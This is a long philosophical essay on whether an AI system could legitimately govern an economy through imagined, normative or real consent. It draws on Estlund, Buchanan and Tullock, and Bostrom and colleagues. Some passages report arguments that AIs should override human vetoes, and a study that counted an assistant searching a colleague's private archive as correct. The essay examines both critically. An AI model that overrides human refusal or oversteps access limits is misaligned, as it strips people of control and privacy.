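In the June 2026 essay, a guest post for a research organization, Bentham's Bulldog defends a bolder plan in which AI systems that reflect carefully on moral questions, and change their values when they find good arguments, should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. One reason is that they could be wiser, kinder and faster than we are. Another is based on what we would want on reflection. If your drink is poisoned and you would not want it if you knew, you already have a reason not to drink it. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if further reflection would lead you to pursue some aim, you likewise have a reason to pursue it now. On this view, if there are moral truths, they are roughly what your ideally reflective self would care about, so you should revise your values when they conflict with those truths.

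In the comments on the essay on Forethought's site, one reader posted a critique they had asked an AI to write. According to the critique, learning about the poison does not change your goal of staying alive, whereas moral reflection might change your goals. This is a good objection. The Christian Scientist might lose her faith if she reflected long enough under ideal conditions, but the doctors can't treat her as if she already had.

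Your reason not to drink what is in the glass also doesn't give a stranger authority over your kitchen, though he may perhaps knock the glass out of your hand if there is no time to explain. Enoch discusses a similar case, based on one of John Stuart Mill's, in which someone holds you back from an unsafe bridge because the two of you share no language and the interpreter has not arrived. Bentham's Bulldog expects that advanced technology will require decisions faster than any human can make them, and in such an emergency an AI system could be in the position of the person who holds you back. Setting rents for the next thirty years is not an emergency, and there is time to talk with the people affected first.

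Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence before AIs are given power. It should show that they are not hiding harmful motives, are good at philosophy, have preferences that are stable but open to argument, and have done well at less important tasks, such as running a company. Governments could also require AIs from several competing companies to agree on a plan, so that no single developer could impose its own values.

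These precautions are sensible, but they probably would not reveal a moral error. The critic in the comments points out that philosophers have no agreed answers against which to check an AI's work, and that AIs trained on similar data may share blind spots. Bentham's Bulldog also expects the right moral view to look bizarre to us. If an AI recommended something that seemed monstrous, people would have to decide whether it had malfunctioned or made a discovery. The essay's answer is to establish first that the AI is good at philosophy and then to trust it, leaving the details to later essays.

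Finding out what people value is difficult too. Another reader at Forethought, who voted for Brexit, complains that people keep explaining why and always get it wrong. The reader doubts that even a superintelligence could infer someone's true values from a vote. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains more generally that the same behavior can fit very different accounts of what a person wants, including the absurd one that she is trying to frustrate her own desires. To choose between these accounts, an AI needs assumptions about how people think and where they go wrong.

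The essay gives a person's refusal little weight once the AIs have proved themselves. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto to letting a chess beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's moves, and argues that the most valuable moral corrections are likely to be the ones people resist. The comparison is imperfect because the beginner and Carlsen agree about what counts as winning, while the landlord and the cleaner may not. But Bentham's Bulldog also says that an early handoff should ideally be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention, which would make the system a removable allocator, at least to begin with.

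Bentham's Bulldog takes the worry about disenfranchising people seriously and gives several replies to it:

- If it is wrong to exclude people from decisions, AIs that are better than us at moral reasoning will realize this and leave more decisions to people.
- Most minds in the future may be digital, and humans might give them no rights at all. A handoff could reduce the total amount of disenfranchisement, and might even come about by giving AIs the vote.
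- Humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.
- We already let representatives decide for us, and we don't let children vote. Nor would we ask people who know nothing about cancer to choose which treatments to develop. Perhaps democratic participation is valuable only because it leads to good decisions.
- Even if participation matters in itself, the welfare of billions of future beings for every human alive could outweigh it.

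The reply about dividing up the universe is the most attractive, but it does not support the allocator, because wages and rents on Earth are exactly what people would keep for themselves under that compromise. The replies about digital minds and future beings are hard to dismiss if such minds could be conscious, though they bear more on who should govern distant galaxies than on who should assign housing on Earth. The comparison with representatives supports an allocator that people have chosen and can remove, because voters choose their representatives and can remove them.

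If participation is valuable only for its results, then sovereignty is not a separate concern, and Enoch's objection loses its force. But the defender would then be inferring authority from expertise and would not need an imagined agreement.

### Estimating what people would agree to

A more modest proposal uses imagined agreements to guide an AI's individual decisions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, including Iason Gabriel, 2025) takes as its ideal the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they had perfect information and unlimited time to negotiate. Working this out usually takes too many resources, so the paper suggests that an AI should approximate it. Depending on the stakes, the AI could follow an ordinary rule, simulate a negotiation, or bring real people together to bargain.

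They offer one way to make this precise. Let *u* stand for a person's utility, and Δ*u* for how much she gains from an arrangement compared with having no agreement. The AI chooses the method *m* that maximizes

E[Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ − *C*],

where the gains come from the arrangement that the method selects, *C* is the cost of using the method, and E means the expected value. Multiplying the gains instead of adding them favors arrangements from which everyone benefits. A simulated negotiation is worth its cost only if it improves the arrangement enough.

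Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 stories about AI agents. Half were hard cases, where breaking a rule would benefit everyone. In the other half, breaking the rule would do serious harm for a small benefit. In one hard case, an AI assistant needs an old work email to save a project. The email is in the private archive of a colleague called Chloe, who can't be reached, and the assistant normally may not search private archives. If the project succeeds, the team will share a $1.2 million bonus and Chloe will keep her job for two more years.

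The models did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones when told to follow rules. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were almost always right but produced the most text. Models that first chose between the two methods fell in between, with good accuracy and less text than simulating a negotiation every time.

The researchers decided which answers counted as "right", and in every hard case the right answer was to break the rule because this would benefit everyone. They also instructed the models in the simulated negotiation to maximize mutual benefit and ignore prior assumptions about rights. The high scores show that models can apply this standard when asked, but not that people like Chloe would agree, since nobody asked any such people.

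How much is idealized depends on how much the AI knows about Chloe. In the most detailed version, it would model her values and interests, much as the doctors try to do for their patient. In less detailed versions, it fills the gaps with reasonable assumptions, such as that she cares more about her bonus than about a brief intrusion on her privacy. The more it assumes, the closer it gets to standard-based consent, and the less it can claim to know what Chloe herself would say.

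Chloe resembles the unconscious patient in that she is out of reach, the decision is urgent, and the intrusion is small. She will also be back in a few days, and if she is angry, the assistant has clearly made a mistake. A developer could collect thousands of such reactions to measure how often the simulated agreements were wrong. This would be a far better test than the researchers' own labels, but no similar test exists for the extrapolated wishes of humanity.

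In the invented economies, the landlord expects to lose 12 points if the removable allocator replaces the market. Levine and colleagues define a contract as something that leaves each person better off in expectation than they would be without it, so if the market is the starting point, replacing it with the allocator does not qualify. The cleaner could object that starting from the market already favors the landlord, and the formula cannot settle that dispute.

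Suppose instead that everyone keeps the same rank under an allocator. The expected gains are 28, 18 and 8 points with the removable allocator, for a product of 4,032, and 36.5, 26 and 15.5 points with the permanent one, for a product of about 14,700. A system that chose the larger product would therefore recommend the permanent allocator. These figures leave out how much people value being able to dismiss the allocator, which the system would have to ask them.

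Levine and colleagues still consider real bargaining particularly important in new situations where many parties need a definite agreement, and they mention legislatures and citizens' assemblies as examples. Putting an AI in charge of an economy is plainly such a situation. In another of their examples, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbors have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. An AI that knew this could advise the police not to break up the party, and it would only be relaying consent the neighbors had actually given.

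Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, reject the goal of aligning a single powerful AI with the combined preferences of humanity. They want many AI systems, each following standards negotiated for its role by the people it affects. Tenants might agree on rules for a system that matches families to flats, and patients and nurses on different rules for one that schedules operations. If the landlord took part in the negotiations over rents and still refused, a simulation that predicted his agreement would have been wrong. Anyone defending a decision to overrule him would have to argue that he had no right to refuse.

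## Appealing to a duty to agree

A defender who cannot show that the landlord has agreed to the AI allocator can still argue that the landlord ought to agree. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, developed this idea into the theory of normative consent, which holds that a wrongful refusal to consent to authority has no effect.

### How a refusal could be void

Most people who think authority depends on consent accept that some consent is void. For example, a man who promises at gunpoint to obey a gang owes it nothing. But on the usual view, anyone who refuses to consent to an authority is free of it, however bad her reasons. Estlund asks why consent has to meet standards when refusal does not.

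The comparison with duress gives Estlund's argument little support by itself. We disregard consent at gunpoint because it doesn't express what the man wants, whereas a wrongful refusal may express exactly what the refuser wants. A closer parallel is someone who sincerely agrees to become a slave. Many people think his consent is void too, because of what he is agreeing to, so they already let morality cancel a sincere choice. Estlund concedes that this parallel has no force against anyone who would let the man enslave himself.

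Estlund's main example is a plane crash. A flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, that she needs him to do as she says, and he refuses. If authority requires consent, Joe has no duty to obey her because, as Estlund puts it, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable." Estlund finds this hard to believe.

1. If Joe had agreed to obey the attendant, he would have had a duty to obey her.
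2. It is wrong for Joe to refuse.
3. When it is wrong to refuse an authority, the refusal is void.
4. When a refusal is void, the person has the same duty to obey as if he had agreed.
5. So Joe has a duty to obey the attendant.

Estlund doesn't claim to have proved the third line. In 2011 he described normative consent as a "provisional leap," meaning a premise worth adopting for a while to see what sort of theory it would support.

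### Following instructions and accepting a director

Joe might have a duty to do what the attendant tells him to do without having a duty to accept her as the person in charge. Suppose she sends him for the bandages, and he correctly believes it would be wiser to secure the fresh water first. If his only duty were to help the injured as well as he could, he should ignore her and get the water. Estlund thinks he should fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high. If Estlund is right, Joe has a duty to follow her instructions even when she makes smaller mistakes, and that means he has a duty to accept her as the person in charge.

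In *Consent and Its Cousins*, Edmundson (2011) imagines a rival to the attendant, a former child actor called George "Foghorn" Wilson, who starts ordering people around after a crash. The passengers should do what he shouts, because everyone can hear him and they need to work together. Estlund replies that Foghorn stops being their leader as soon as he points them in the wrong direction, so he never had authority. The attendant differs from Foghorn partly because of her training, but inferring her authority from her training alone would be the expert/boss fallacy.

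An AI system that plans delivery routes could easily be like Foghorn. Drivers would have good reason to follow its routes, but a driver who knew a quicker road should take it. The system would have authority only if that driver had a duty to take the slower road because the system assigned it.

### People who never had the chance to agree

Estlund considers what he calls the opportunity objection: most citizens, unlike Joe, never get a chance to consent, and nobody can wrongly refuse an offer that nobody made. He answers it by comparing two cases. In the first, Jodi can accept or reject an authority, and it would be wrong to reject it. The second is the same except that nobody asks her. If her refusal would have been void, she would have been under the authority whatever she said, so not asking her deprived her only of a choice that would have had no effect.

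This is a good answer when anyone can see that refusing would be wrong. In other cases, we find out by asking people. *Normative Consent and Authority*, a later chapter by Estlund, describes Jen, who has said she will help Len clean the garage some Saturday soon. Len asks her to do as he says tomorrow. She may refuse if she has important plans, but otherwise refusing may well be wrong. Len can't tell which until he asks. A company that installed an allocator without asking would be guessing that none of millions of people had a good enough reason to refuse.

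### What a void refusal does not permit

Some refusals are binding even though they are wrong. Suppose you have lent me your car several times, and I won't lend you mine for a trip to the cinema even though I don't need it. Estlund says that I am acting wrongly but that you still may not take my car. He also says that a partner's refusal forbids sex even if an earlier promise makes the refusal wrong. But if your roommate never lets you play the stereo, his refusals eventually become void.

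Estlund admits he has no criterion for telling these cases apart. But he says a void refusal of authority only gives someone a duty to obey. It doesn't permit anybody to interfere with her body or property, or even to issue the commands.

Estlund relies on this limit to answer another of Edmundson's examples, in which a rich man wrongly refuses to give $5 to a destitute person who needs food. Edmundson argues that if wrongful refusals can be void, we should be able to treat the man as having already handed over the money. Estlund replies that this would permit the destitute person to do things to the rich man, such as keeping him away from the bill, whereas "normative consent permits nothing."

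That is a serious limitation for an allocator, which by definition can have its decisions enforced. If the landlord's refusal were void, he would have a duty to pay what the allocator told him to pay, but that alone would not entitle the allocator to debit his account. Estlund calls permission to enforce commands "legitimacy", and he says in *Reply to Commentators* (Estlund 2009) that normative consent is not meant to establish it. The theory could therefore supply only part of a right to rule.

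Even that part is insecure. A tax can take a large share of someone's income, while a gentle touch may burden her very little. Yet the theory has to treat a wrongful refusal to accept the duty to pay as void, but not a wrongful refusal of the touch. Estlund suggests that people have a stronger interest in avoiding interference than in avoiding duties. He acknowledges that he hasn't explained why, and that the theory needs more work before anyone should accept it.

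### Whether the duty does all the work

It would be wrong for Joe to refuse, presumably because people are hurt and the attendant knows how to organize help. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argues that those facts could give her authority directly, without any appeal to consent.

Estlund answers that Sreenivasan has not explained how the facts behind a duty to agree could create authority without the agreement. Suppose someone says that you may take his car only if you have a contract with him. To refute him, a critic must produce a simpler theory, on which the facts that led to the contract would have permitted you to take the car anyway, and not just suggest that such a theory might exist. One candidate is that people have authority whenever it would be better if others obeyed them. Estlund rejects it because a duty to obey can exist even when weightier duties make it better to disobey.

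He also notes that the authority still exists if Sreenivasan is right. A defender of the allocator could say this too, but she would have to give up the hypothetical contract unless she could show that the imagined agreement is a further ground for the authority, as Estlund thinks it can be.

Frank (2016), in *Against Normative Consent*, supports this point with a dilemma. If Joe already has a duty to obey the attendant, agreeing to obey her adds nothing. If he has only a general duty to help, he can choose how to fulfill it, so he does not have to agree to obey anyone. Frank compares the second possibility to neighbors who have promised to lend each other a garden tool once a month. When one neighbor asks, the other has to lend a tool but can choose which one.

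But circumstances can leave him without that choice. If the hedge trimmer is the only tool he owns, he has to lend it, even though the promise never mentioned hedge trimmers. Similarly, doing as the attendant says may be Joe's only useful way to help. Frank anticipates this reply and says that whatever rules out the other options then directly gives Joe a duty to obey. But this is Sreenivasan's objection again, and it leaves the attendant in charge. Frank's dilemma is a stronger objection when people have several good ways of doing what they ought to do.

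Daniel Koltonski (2013), in a paper also called *Normative Consent and Authority*, argues that the theory is incoherent because it relies on a hypothetical situation that it makes morally impossible. Joe is supposed to be in the position he would be in if his consent had put him under the attendant's authority. But if he is under her authority whether or not he consents, his consent could never have put him there. Estlund replies that we can compare Joe with someone in a world where authority does depend on consent. That world must be logically possible, but people there needn't be right about morality. This reply seems fair, since an atheist can work out what people would owe to God if there were one.

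Frank reports Koltonski's simpler objection that consent changes people's duties, while refusal normally leaves them as they were. This objection is harder to answer. If Joe had no duty to obey before the attendant spoke, canceling his refusal might just return him to that position. Hagemeier (2022), in *The Nullity of Non-Consent Revisited*, develops a similar suggestion by the philosopher Thomas Christiano, that a void refusal may count as neither a yes nor a no. People could then keep asking Joe, whereas an ordinary refusal would have settled the matter. On this view, officials could ask the landlord again, but they could not tell him that he now has to pay.

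The comparison with void consent doesn't rule this out. Estlund has to rely on the crash case itself, where most people would probably say that Joe must do more than listen to a second request. So the theory is most convincing in emergencies, which makes it a weak basis for putting a machine permanently in charge of an economy.

### Whether citizens have a duty to agree

Estlund wants the theory to cover democratic states as well as plane crashes, so he needs to show that citizens would be wrong to refuse their state's authority. He argues that a society has to get most people committed to obeying the law, and that everyone should do their share by promising to obey. In a 2011 symposium in the journal *Ethics*, Henry Richardson objected that people in an established society may already trust each other to comply, in which case nobody needs the promise.

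Estlund replies that there is a "compliance gap" between how much people obey the law now and how much they would obey it if they believed they had a duty to. He cites an official estimate that tax evasion cost the United States $353 billion in 2001. If promises would recover enough of that money for urgent public projects, people might have a duty to make them. But he admits we can only guess how many evaders think they are doing nothing wrong, and calls his conclusion a conjecture.

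This reason for a duty to agree would be weaker under an AI allocator, because people's commitment matters less the better an allocator can enforce its decisions. If the AI paid every wage and collected every rent electronically, people would have few chances to cheat, so their promises would add little.

Edmundson's broader complaint is that theories like Estlund's share too few of the virtues of real consent to show that people must obey a state. If a friend agrees to help you move house and follow your directions, you can be grateful even before she starts, but you have nothing to thank her for if she should have agreed and didn't. Estlund accepts this difference but says that only the duty to obey has to be the same in both cases. That may be enough for a theory of authority, but a defender who relies on normative consent shouldn't describe the result as rule by agreement.

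### A famine

Suppose a region of one million people has lost its harvest and its officials can no longer manage supplies. Each person needs 400 grams of grain a day, so the region needs 36,000 tonnes to last the three months until the next harvest. Private warehouses hold 40,000 tonnes. Only an AI system can organize the supplies in time, and it asks for authority over grain, fuel and trucks for three months. One warehouse owner refuses to agree, though he would get a fair price for his 200 tonnes.

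His refusal is almost certainly wrong. His grain would feed about 5,500 people until the harvest, and the region would run short if owners held back more than a tenth of the total. Estlund gives the example of saving a drowning person, a task so urgent that whoever is well placed to organize the rescue can call on others to help. Relieving a famine is the same sort of task on a much larger scale.

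The owner needs good reason to trust the system. Joe can see the attendant's uniform, and the owner would need similar evidence, such as the system's record in earlier shortages. He wouldn't need certainty, because a 5% chance that the system will fail is a weak reason to refuse when people will starve without it.

It is less obvious that he has to accept the AI as his director. If officials could check its plan within an hour and issue the orders themselves, he would have a duty to obey the officials, and the AI would only be advising them. He has a duty to accept the AI as director only if waiting for human approval would cause deaths, perhaps because roads flood and trucks break down faster than officials can review changes to the plan. In that case he should put up with modest errors, such as a truck that goes to the second-neediest town first, but he should not obey an order to let a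 village starve.

The duty covers grain, fuel and transport, and it might require drivers to work longer hours. It doesn't extend to rents, or to wages in industries unrelated to the famine. Some people could also reasonably refuse particular orders. A driver whose mother is dying could refuse to leave her for a week, much as Jen could refuse Len if she had important plans.

The authority might also end early. Suppose a competent relief agency arrives after seven weeks. It would not have been wrong for the owner to agree at the start only on condition that the AI's powers lapse once someone else could do the job. If normative consent binds him only to what it would have been wrong to refuse, he is free of the AI's authority when the agency arrives, even though the AI asked for three months.

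None of this entitles the AI to have soldiers break into the warehouse. Starvation might justify the break-in, just as Edmundson allows that a destitute person in extremely dire circumstances might be justified in taking the $5 by force. But the justification would then be necessity, which would apply whether or not the owner was under the AI's authority.

The case for temporary authority is strong partly because it doesn't depend on Estlund being right about consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes "functionalist" theories, which hold that a state has authority when its rule is necessary for some morally urgent end, regardless of what its subjects have agreed to. Someone who accepted Sreenivasan's objection could still defend the AI's three months in charge on those grounds.

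### A prosperous economy

In the invented economies, the removable allocator would raise average welfare from 50 to 68, allowing for the chance of failure. Suppose that nobody is starving, an elected government is doing a tolerable job, and the landlord refuses.

A gain of 18 points is very large, but great value doesn't by itself give anyone a claim on other people's obedience. Estlund imagines that his religion is true and that a temple to his god would be enormously valuable. Even then, you would have no duty to obey his orders to help build it. Much of what the allocator offers is like the temple in this respect. Almost half of the total gain would go to the middle and highest places, and it is hard to see why the landlord would be wrong to turn down an authority that made comfortable people more comfortable.

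The allocator would raise the lowest place from 30 to an expected 58. If life at 30 means skipped meals and an unheated flat, the landlord may well have a duty to help the cleaner, but he could do that without agreeing to the allocator. Suppose the elected government could raise the lowest place to 45 by taxing landlords more. If he supported the tax and paid it, he could fairly say that he was doing his part. The allocator would still be expected to do 13 points better, so the defender would have to show that settling for 45 is wrong rather than just second best.

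Simmons argues that a general duty to promote justice doesn't single out one institution. Functionalists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a state sets the rules of property and exchange that determine what people owe each other, so everyone in a territory has to follow the same ones. This is a good defense of an existing government, but it counts against an allocator that would replace one, since people in the prosperous economy already have a common set of rules.

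The defender can get some help from Estlund's example of a state that collects taxes for national defense but doesn't always share the burden fairly. Estlund thinks it could still be wrong to refuse the state's authority, provided the state makes a competent effort to be fair. By the same reasoning, the landlord couldn't reject an allocator just because it would sometimes charge him too much. But national defense needs nearly everyone's contribution, and the defender would have to show that raising the lowest place from 45 to 58 does too.

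How much a person must give up by agreeing also matters. The attendant wants Joe's obedience for perhaps an hour. The landlord would have to accept direction over his income for years, expect to lose 12 points, and run a 5% risk of ending up at 20. People can have a duty to make large sacrifices to save lives, but it is much more doubtful that they have a duty to make them for a better average.

If there is a duty to agree, it supports only fairly narrow powers. The cleaner's poverty might justify letting an AI system set benefits and the taxes that pay for them, if no human agency could do so acceptably. It wouldn't justify letting the system decide where she works or where companies build factories.

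Poverty has no fixed end date, so a defender could argue that these powers should last as long as poverty does. But the powers would still depend on it being wrong to refuse them, and refusal could become permissible as soon as the government found another acceptable way to help. A removable allocator could then be removed, while a permanent one would go on giving orders to people who were now free to refuse. As long as a removable allocator is available, people do nothing wrong by insisting on the power to dismiss it, so normative consent cannot support a permanent one.

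A duty to agree could justify a standing AI allocator, even a removable one, only if some urgent task continued indefinitely and no elected government could do it acceptably, even with advice from the same AI. Defenders would also have to explain why people must let the AI direct them when officials could review its plans, and they would need a separate justification for enforcing its decisions.

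The claim that refusal is wrong must also meet Estlund's own standard, that no one could reasonably object to it. In the famine, the claim that it is wrong to lock up grain while people starve probably meets this standard. In the prosperous economy, reasonable people disagree about whether the landlord must give up human control over incomes to raise the average, so a defender who declared the landlord's refusal void would be taking one side of that disagreement.

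## Putting a real agreement in place of the imagined one

If the owner of Dworkin's painting had actually sold it on Monday, the sale would have bound him on Wednesday. A defender of the AI allocator might therefore ask people to sign an agreement now, while they don't know how they will fare under advanced AI, instead of arguing about what they would have signed. If they agreed, she would have a real contract, made in conditions a little like those behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

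### The veil of uncertainty

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out the basic idea in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book. People arguing about a particular law usually know whether it will help or hurt them, but people choosing the rules for making laws can't predict which disputes will come up over the next few decades, or which side they will be on. Economists call this the veil of uncertainty. It gives each person a selfish reason to prefer rules that work tolerably well for anybody. Unlike Rawls's parties, these people know who they are, but they can't see far enough ahead to rig the rules in their own favor.

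Buchanan and Tullock used the idea to ask how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. Let *n* be that number, out of a total of *N*. Each member expects two kinds of cost:

- *C*(*n*) is the harm she expects from decisions that go against her. It falls as *n* rises, and reaches zero when *n* = *N*, because she then has a veto.
- *D*(*n*) is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises steeply near unanimity, because anyone can hold out for better terms.

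She prefers the *n* that minimizes *C*(*n*) + *D*(*n*). For mosquito control, that might be well short of everyone. When a decision could take away her property, *C*(*n*) stays high until nearly everyone has to agree, so she will want something close to unanimity. A bare majority has no special standing in this theory. Letting a machine reset everyone's income is a decision about property, so a 51% vote for an allocator would be a weak mandate.

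Some people who expect AI to transform the economy think they are already behind such a veil. The more change a person expects, the less she can infer about her future place from her present job, savings and nationality. A lawyer who thinks software may soon do all legal work has a selfish reason to care how society treats people without marketable skills. If she expects a singularity, a period of change so fast that nobody can predict what comes after it, her best guess might be that she will live like a randomly chosen person, which would put her in the position of Harsanyi's chooser. The argument doesn't require a full singularity, because the more change people expect, the more weight they can give to a random person's interests.

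### Dividing the gains before anyone has won

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) make a similar argument about AI that greatly surpasses human abilities. Nobody is sure who will build it, when or where, although some places are more likely than others. Most people also value extra wealth less as they get richer. Nearly everyone would therefore benefit from something like an insurance scheme, in which the winners share part of their gains.

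They think the same is true of power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, even though the expected number of lives is one in both cases.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply this reasoning to the United States and China in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Each country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, so both could gain by promising to share. But they have to agree before either wins, because the winner would no longer have a reason to make the deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future with many such deals, in which people who don't mind risk insure the wealth of people who do. In this future, AI systems help the parties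 commit to the deals, and third parties help enforce them.

These would be real contracts, so Dworkin's objection would not apply. But they divide the gains from AI without putting an AI in charge. Bostrom and colleagues' point about power even counts against a permanent allocator, since people who want guaranteed control over their own lives would not give up all say over their income.

Sharing could also make an allocator less necessary. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if world output grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level, 5% of it would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. People could then have much of what the allocator is meant to provide the cleaner without giving a machine authority over wages and rents. Both that much growth and an allocator that doubles the lowest place from 30 to 60 are speculative.

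### What the likely winners already know

Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that their account fails when one group is already dominant and can expect to remain so, because its members have no economic reason to accept rules that give everyone else an equal part. The kind of uncertainty AI creates therefore matters a great deal.

Bostrom and colleagues distinguish concentration, in which wealth becomes more unequal, from permutation, in which future wealth depends less on present wealth. Only permutation prevents people from knowing where they will rank, because everyone can see who will gain if AI just makes the rich richer.

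Permutation can also take different forms. If people draw names from an urn and swap places, everyone has Harsanyi's equal chances, so a billionaire is as likely as anyone else to end up poor. If wealth instead works like lottery tickets, people who start with more can expect to end up with more. The billionaire would then have a reason to insure against bad luck, but no reason to accept an equal share.

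Some economic models suggest that present wealth will matter a lot. In the transformative scenario of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the share of income going to owners of physical capital approaches 100%, and the share going to human work approaches zero. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that AI labor goes to households according to their wealth when the technology arrives. In the proportional version, a household with ten times the wealth gets ten times as much AI labor. If this assumption is roughly right, owners have a fairly good idea of where they will end up.

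The invented economies can show how much uncertainty a deal would need. The cleaner would sign without any, but the landlord has 70 in the market and expects 58 under the removable allocator. Suppose he fears that AI will make him lose his place at the top of the market, and that he would then be equally likely to fall to 50 or 30. If *q* is his chance of staying at the top, the market is worth 70*q* + 40(1 − *q*) to him. That is less than 58 when *q* is below 60%, so he would then sign. A major shareholder in an AI company who faces the same payoffs, but has a 90% chance of staying at the top, values the market at 67 and would refuse.

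A deal therefore becomes harder to reach as it becomes clearer who will win. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies commit early to donating part of any enormous profits, with a threshold such as 1% of world output (about $810 billion in 2017). They argue that American company law permits directors to sign because such profits are so unlikely that the promise costs little in expectation. But *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* points out that the commitment looks cheap because profits are not yet very large. A company that expects a windfall has more to lose by signing, and its directors would find it harder to justify the cost to shareholders.

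A government can also impose a division by law. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public a 50% stake in the country's largest AI companies. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports that an independent commission would manage a fund worth about $7 trillion, and that an initial dividend of 5% would pay everyone about $1,000 a year. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the plan would also fund housing and other public needs. This may be good policy, but it wouldn't be an agreement behind a veil, because the bill applies to companies that are already ahead and their owners can work out what they would lose.

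### Whom a real agreement binds

A windfall clause binds the company that signs it, but an agreement to install an allocator would have to bind everyone whose income the allocator sets, including people who voted against it.

Buchanan and Tullock argue that people can agree unanimously on a voting rule and then accept some results they dislike. But this only moves the problem back a step, since somebody has to decide how to choose the voting rule. They set that question aside and assume unanimity at the first stage, which real countries can't do. A landlord who lost a referendum on the allocator could say that he had never agreed to be bound by referendums either.

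The landlord's complaint would also apply to the taxes he already pays. If a society's elections give its laws authority over people who voted against them, a fair referendum could give an allocator the same authority. He would also have had the chance to campaign, to vote and to hear why other people disagreed with him, none of which he gets from an imagined agreement.

The vote would not cover everyone the system could harm. Bostrom and colleagues mention a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risks of superintelligence. They conclude that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits too. That would compensate her for the risk, but she still would not have consented to it, and a referendum in another country would not give that country's allocator authority over her.

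### Agreeing to something people don't understand

People might also vote for an allocator without knowing what they are approving. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, the philosopher Joe Slater imagines a policy-making AI called Landru. Its proposals are so good that politicians routinely adopt them, and eventually the citizens vote in a referendum to let Landru make all policy decisions. The citizens have actually consented, but Slater thinks something is still missing.

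Slater compares a society that hands everything to Landru to an employer who has told her assistant to decide everything. The assistant does her no wrong by ordering new furniture, but she may still feel that she no longer takes part in decisions that used to be hers. Slater thinks the society likewise stops being the author of its own life.

Slater concludes that authorization has to be regular, because a society is autonomous only if it keeps making important decisions. It also has to be informed, since people can't be responsible for policies if they know nothing about them or the reasons for them. He doesn't say how often people must vote, but he rules out a single vote, so for him a permanent allocator would lack proper authorization even if every citizen had voted for it.

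People can know enough to consent without understanding every detail. Patients who couldn't describe an operation can still know what it is for, what might go wrong and what the alternatives are. Slater similarly asks that the AI's reasons make sense to at least some people, who can explain them to others. Voters wouldn't need to know how an allocator plans each delivery, but they would need to know its goals, how often it has failed, who can change it and how to dismiss it.

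If no human could follow the system's reasoning, people could still judge its deliveries by whether the shops have food, but they couldn't give informed approval to its idea of a fair wage.

Even well-informed voters might be manipulated. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader," an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian had approved the deal. An adviser would help if it were independent, but if the allocator's own developer supplied it, voters would be relying on the same company for both the allocator and the advice about it.

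The deeper difficulty is choosing when to vote. Rawls can hide people's places in society from them while letting them know general facts, but real people tend to learn about both together. If they vote early, the terms are fairer because they know little about who will gain, but they also know little about the allocator. By the time it has a long record, they will also know whom it favors.

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that the period before an intelligence explosion may be the last in which people share the same ignorance about some very important outcomes. But it also warns that people could commit themselves before they are wise enough, and might have no wages with which to recover from a mistake. It recommends that people show they understand a deal before making it, that the law cap the share of future resources they can stake, and that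 there be ways to void clearly misconceived deals. A permanent allocator would violate the last two conditions, since people would stake their whole economy on it and could never withdraw.

A society could reduce the problem by splitting the decision. It could agree early on how to share the gains from AI and what majority an allocator would need for approval, then vote on a particular system only after testing it in one city or industry. It would then benefit from people's uncertainty about their own places when setting the terms, and from what they had learned about the system when voting on it.

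### What the imagined agreement can still do

Hypothetical contracts would still be useful before a real vote. Suppose officials receive fifty draft charters for an allocator. They could ask which ones people might accept without knowing their own place in society, and drop a draft that exempts the developer's shareholders from every cut in income. Voters would then have fewer drafts to read. But officials would also gain power over which options voters see, so they should publish the drafts they reject and let citizens petition to restore them.

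The imagined agreement can also expose unfair terms in a real one. Suppose a company offers to pay a year's rent for everyone who votes for its permanent allocator. A cleaner who is behind on her rent might well accept. Her vote would be real, but she would be voting that way because she is poor. If people would reject the offer when they didn't know whether they would need the money, that is good evidence that the company is exploiting her need.

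An imagined agreement may justify a temporary arrangement when there is no time to ask people. Suppose a cyberattack destroys a country's payroll and benefits records, and only an AI system can restore payments before people run out of food. The government could reasonably guess that people would want the system to pay them roughly what they received last month. It would have no similar basis for guessing that they wanted the system to cut the landlord's income and raise the cleaner's. The arrangement should therefore stay close to what people already had and end as soon as the government can hold a vote. As in a famine, the emergency itself provides much of the justification, and the imagined agreement mainly helps determine what the system should do in the meantime.

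### Why the right to withdraw matters more after an imagined approval

The power to dismiss an allocator lets people who voted for it correct a mistake or change their minds. If their approval was only imagined, dismissing it may be the first real decision they get to make about it, and they would never get to make one if the allocator were permanent.

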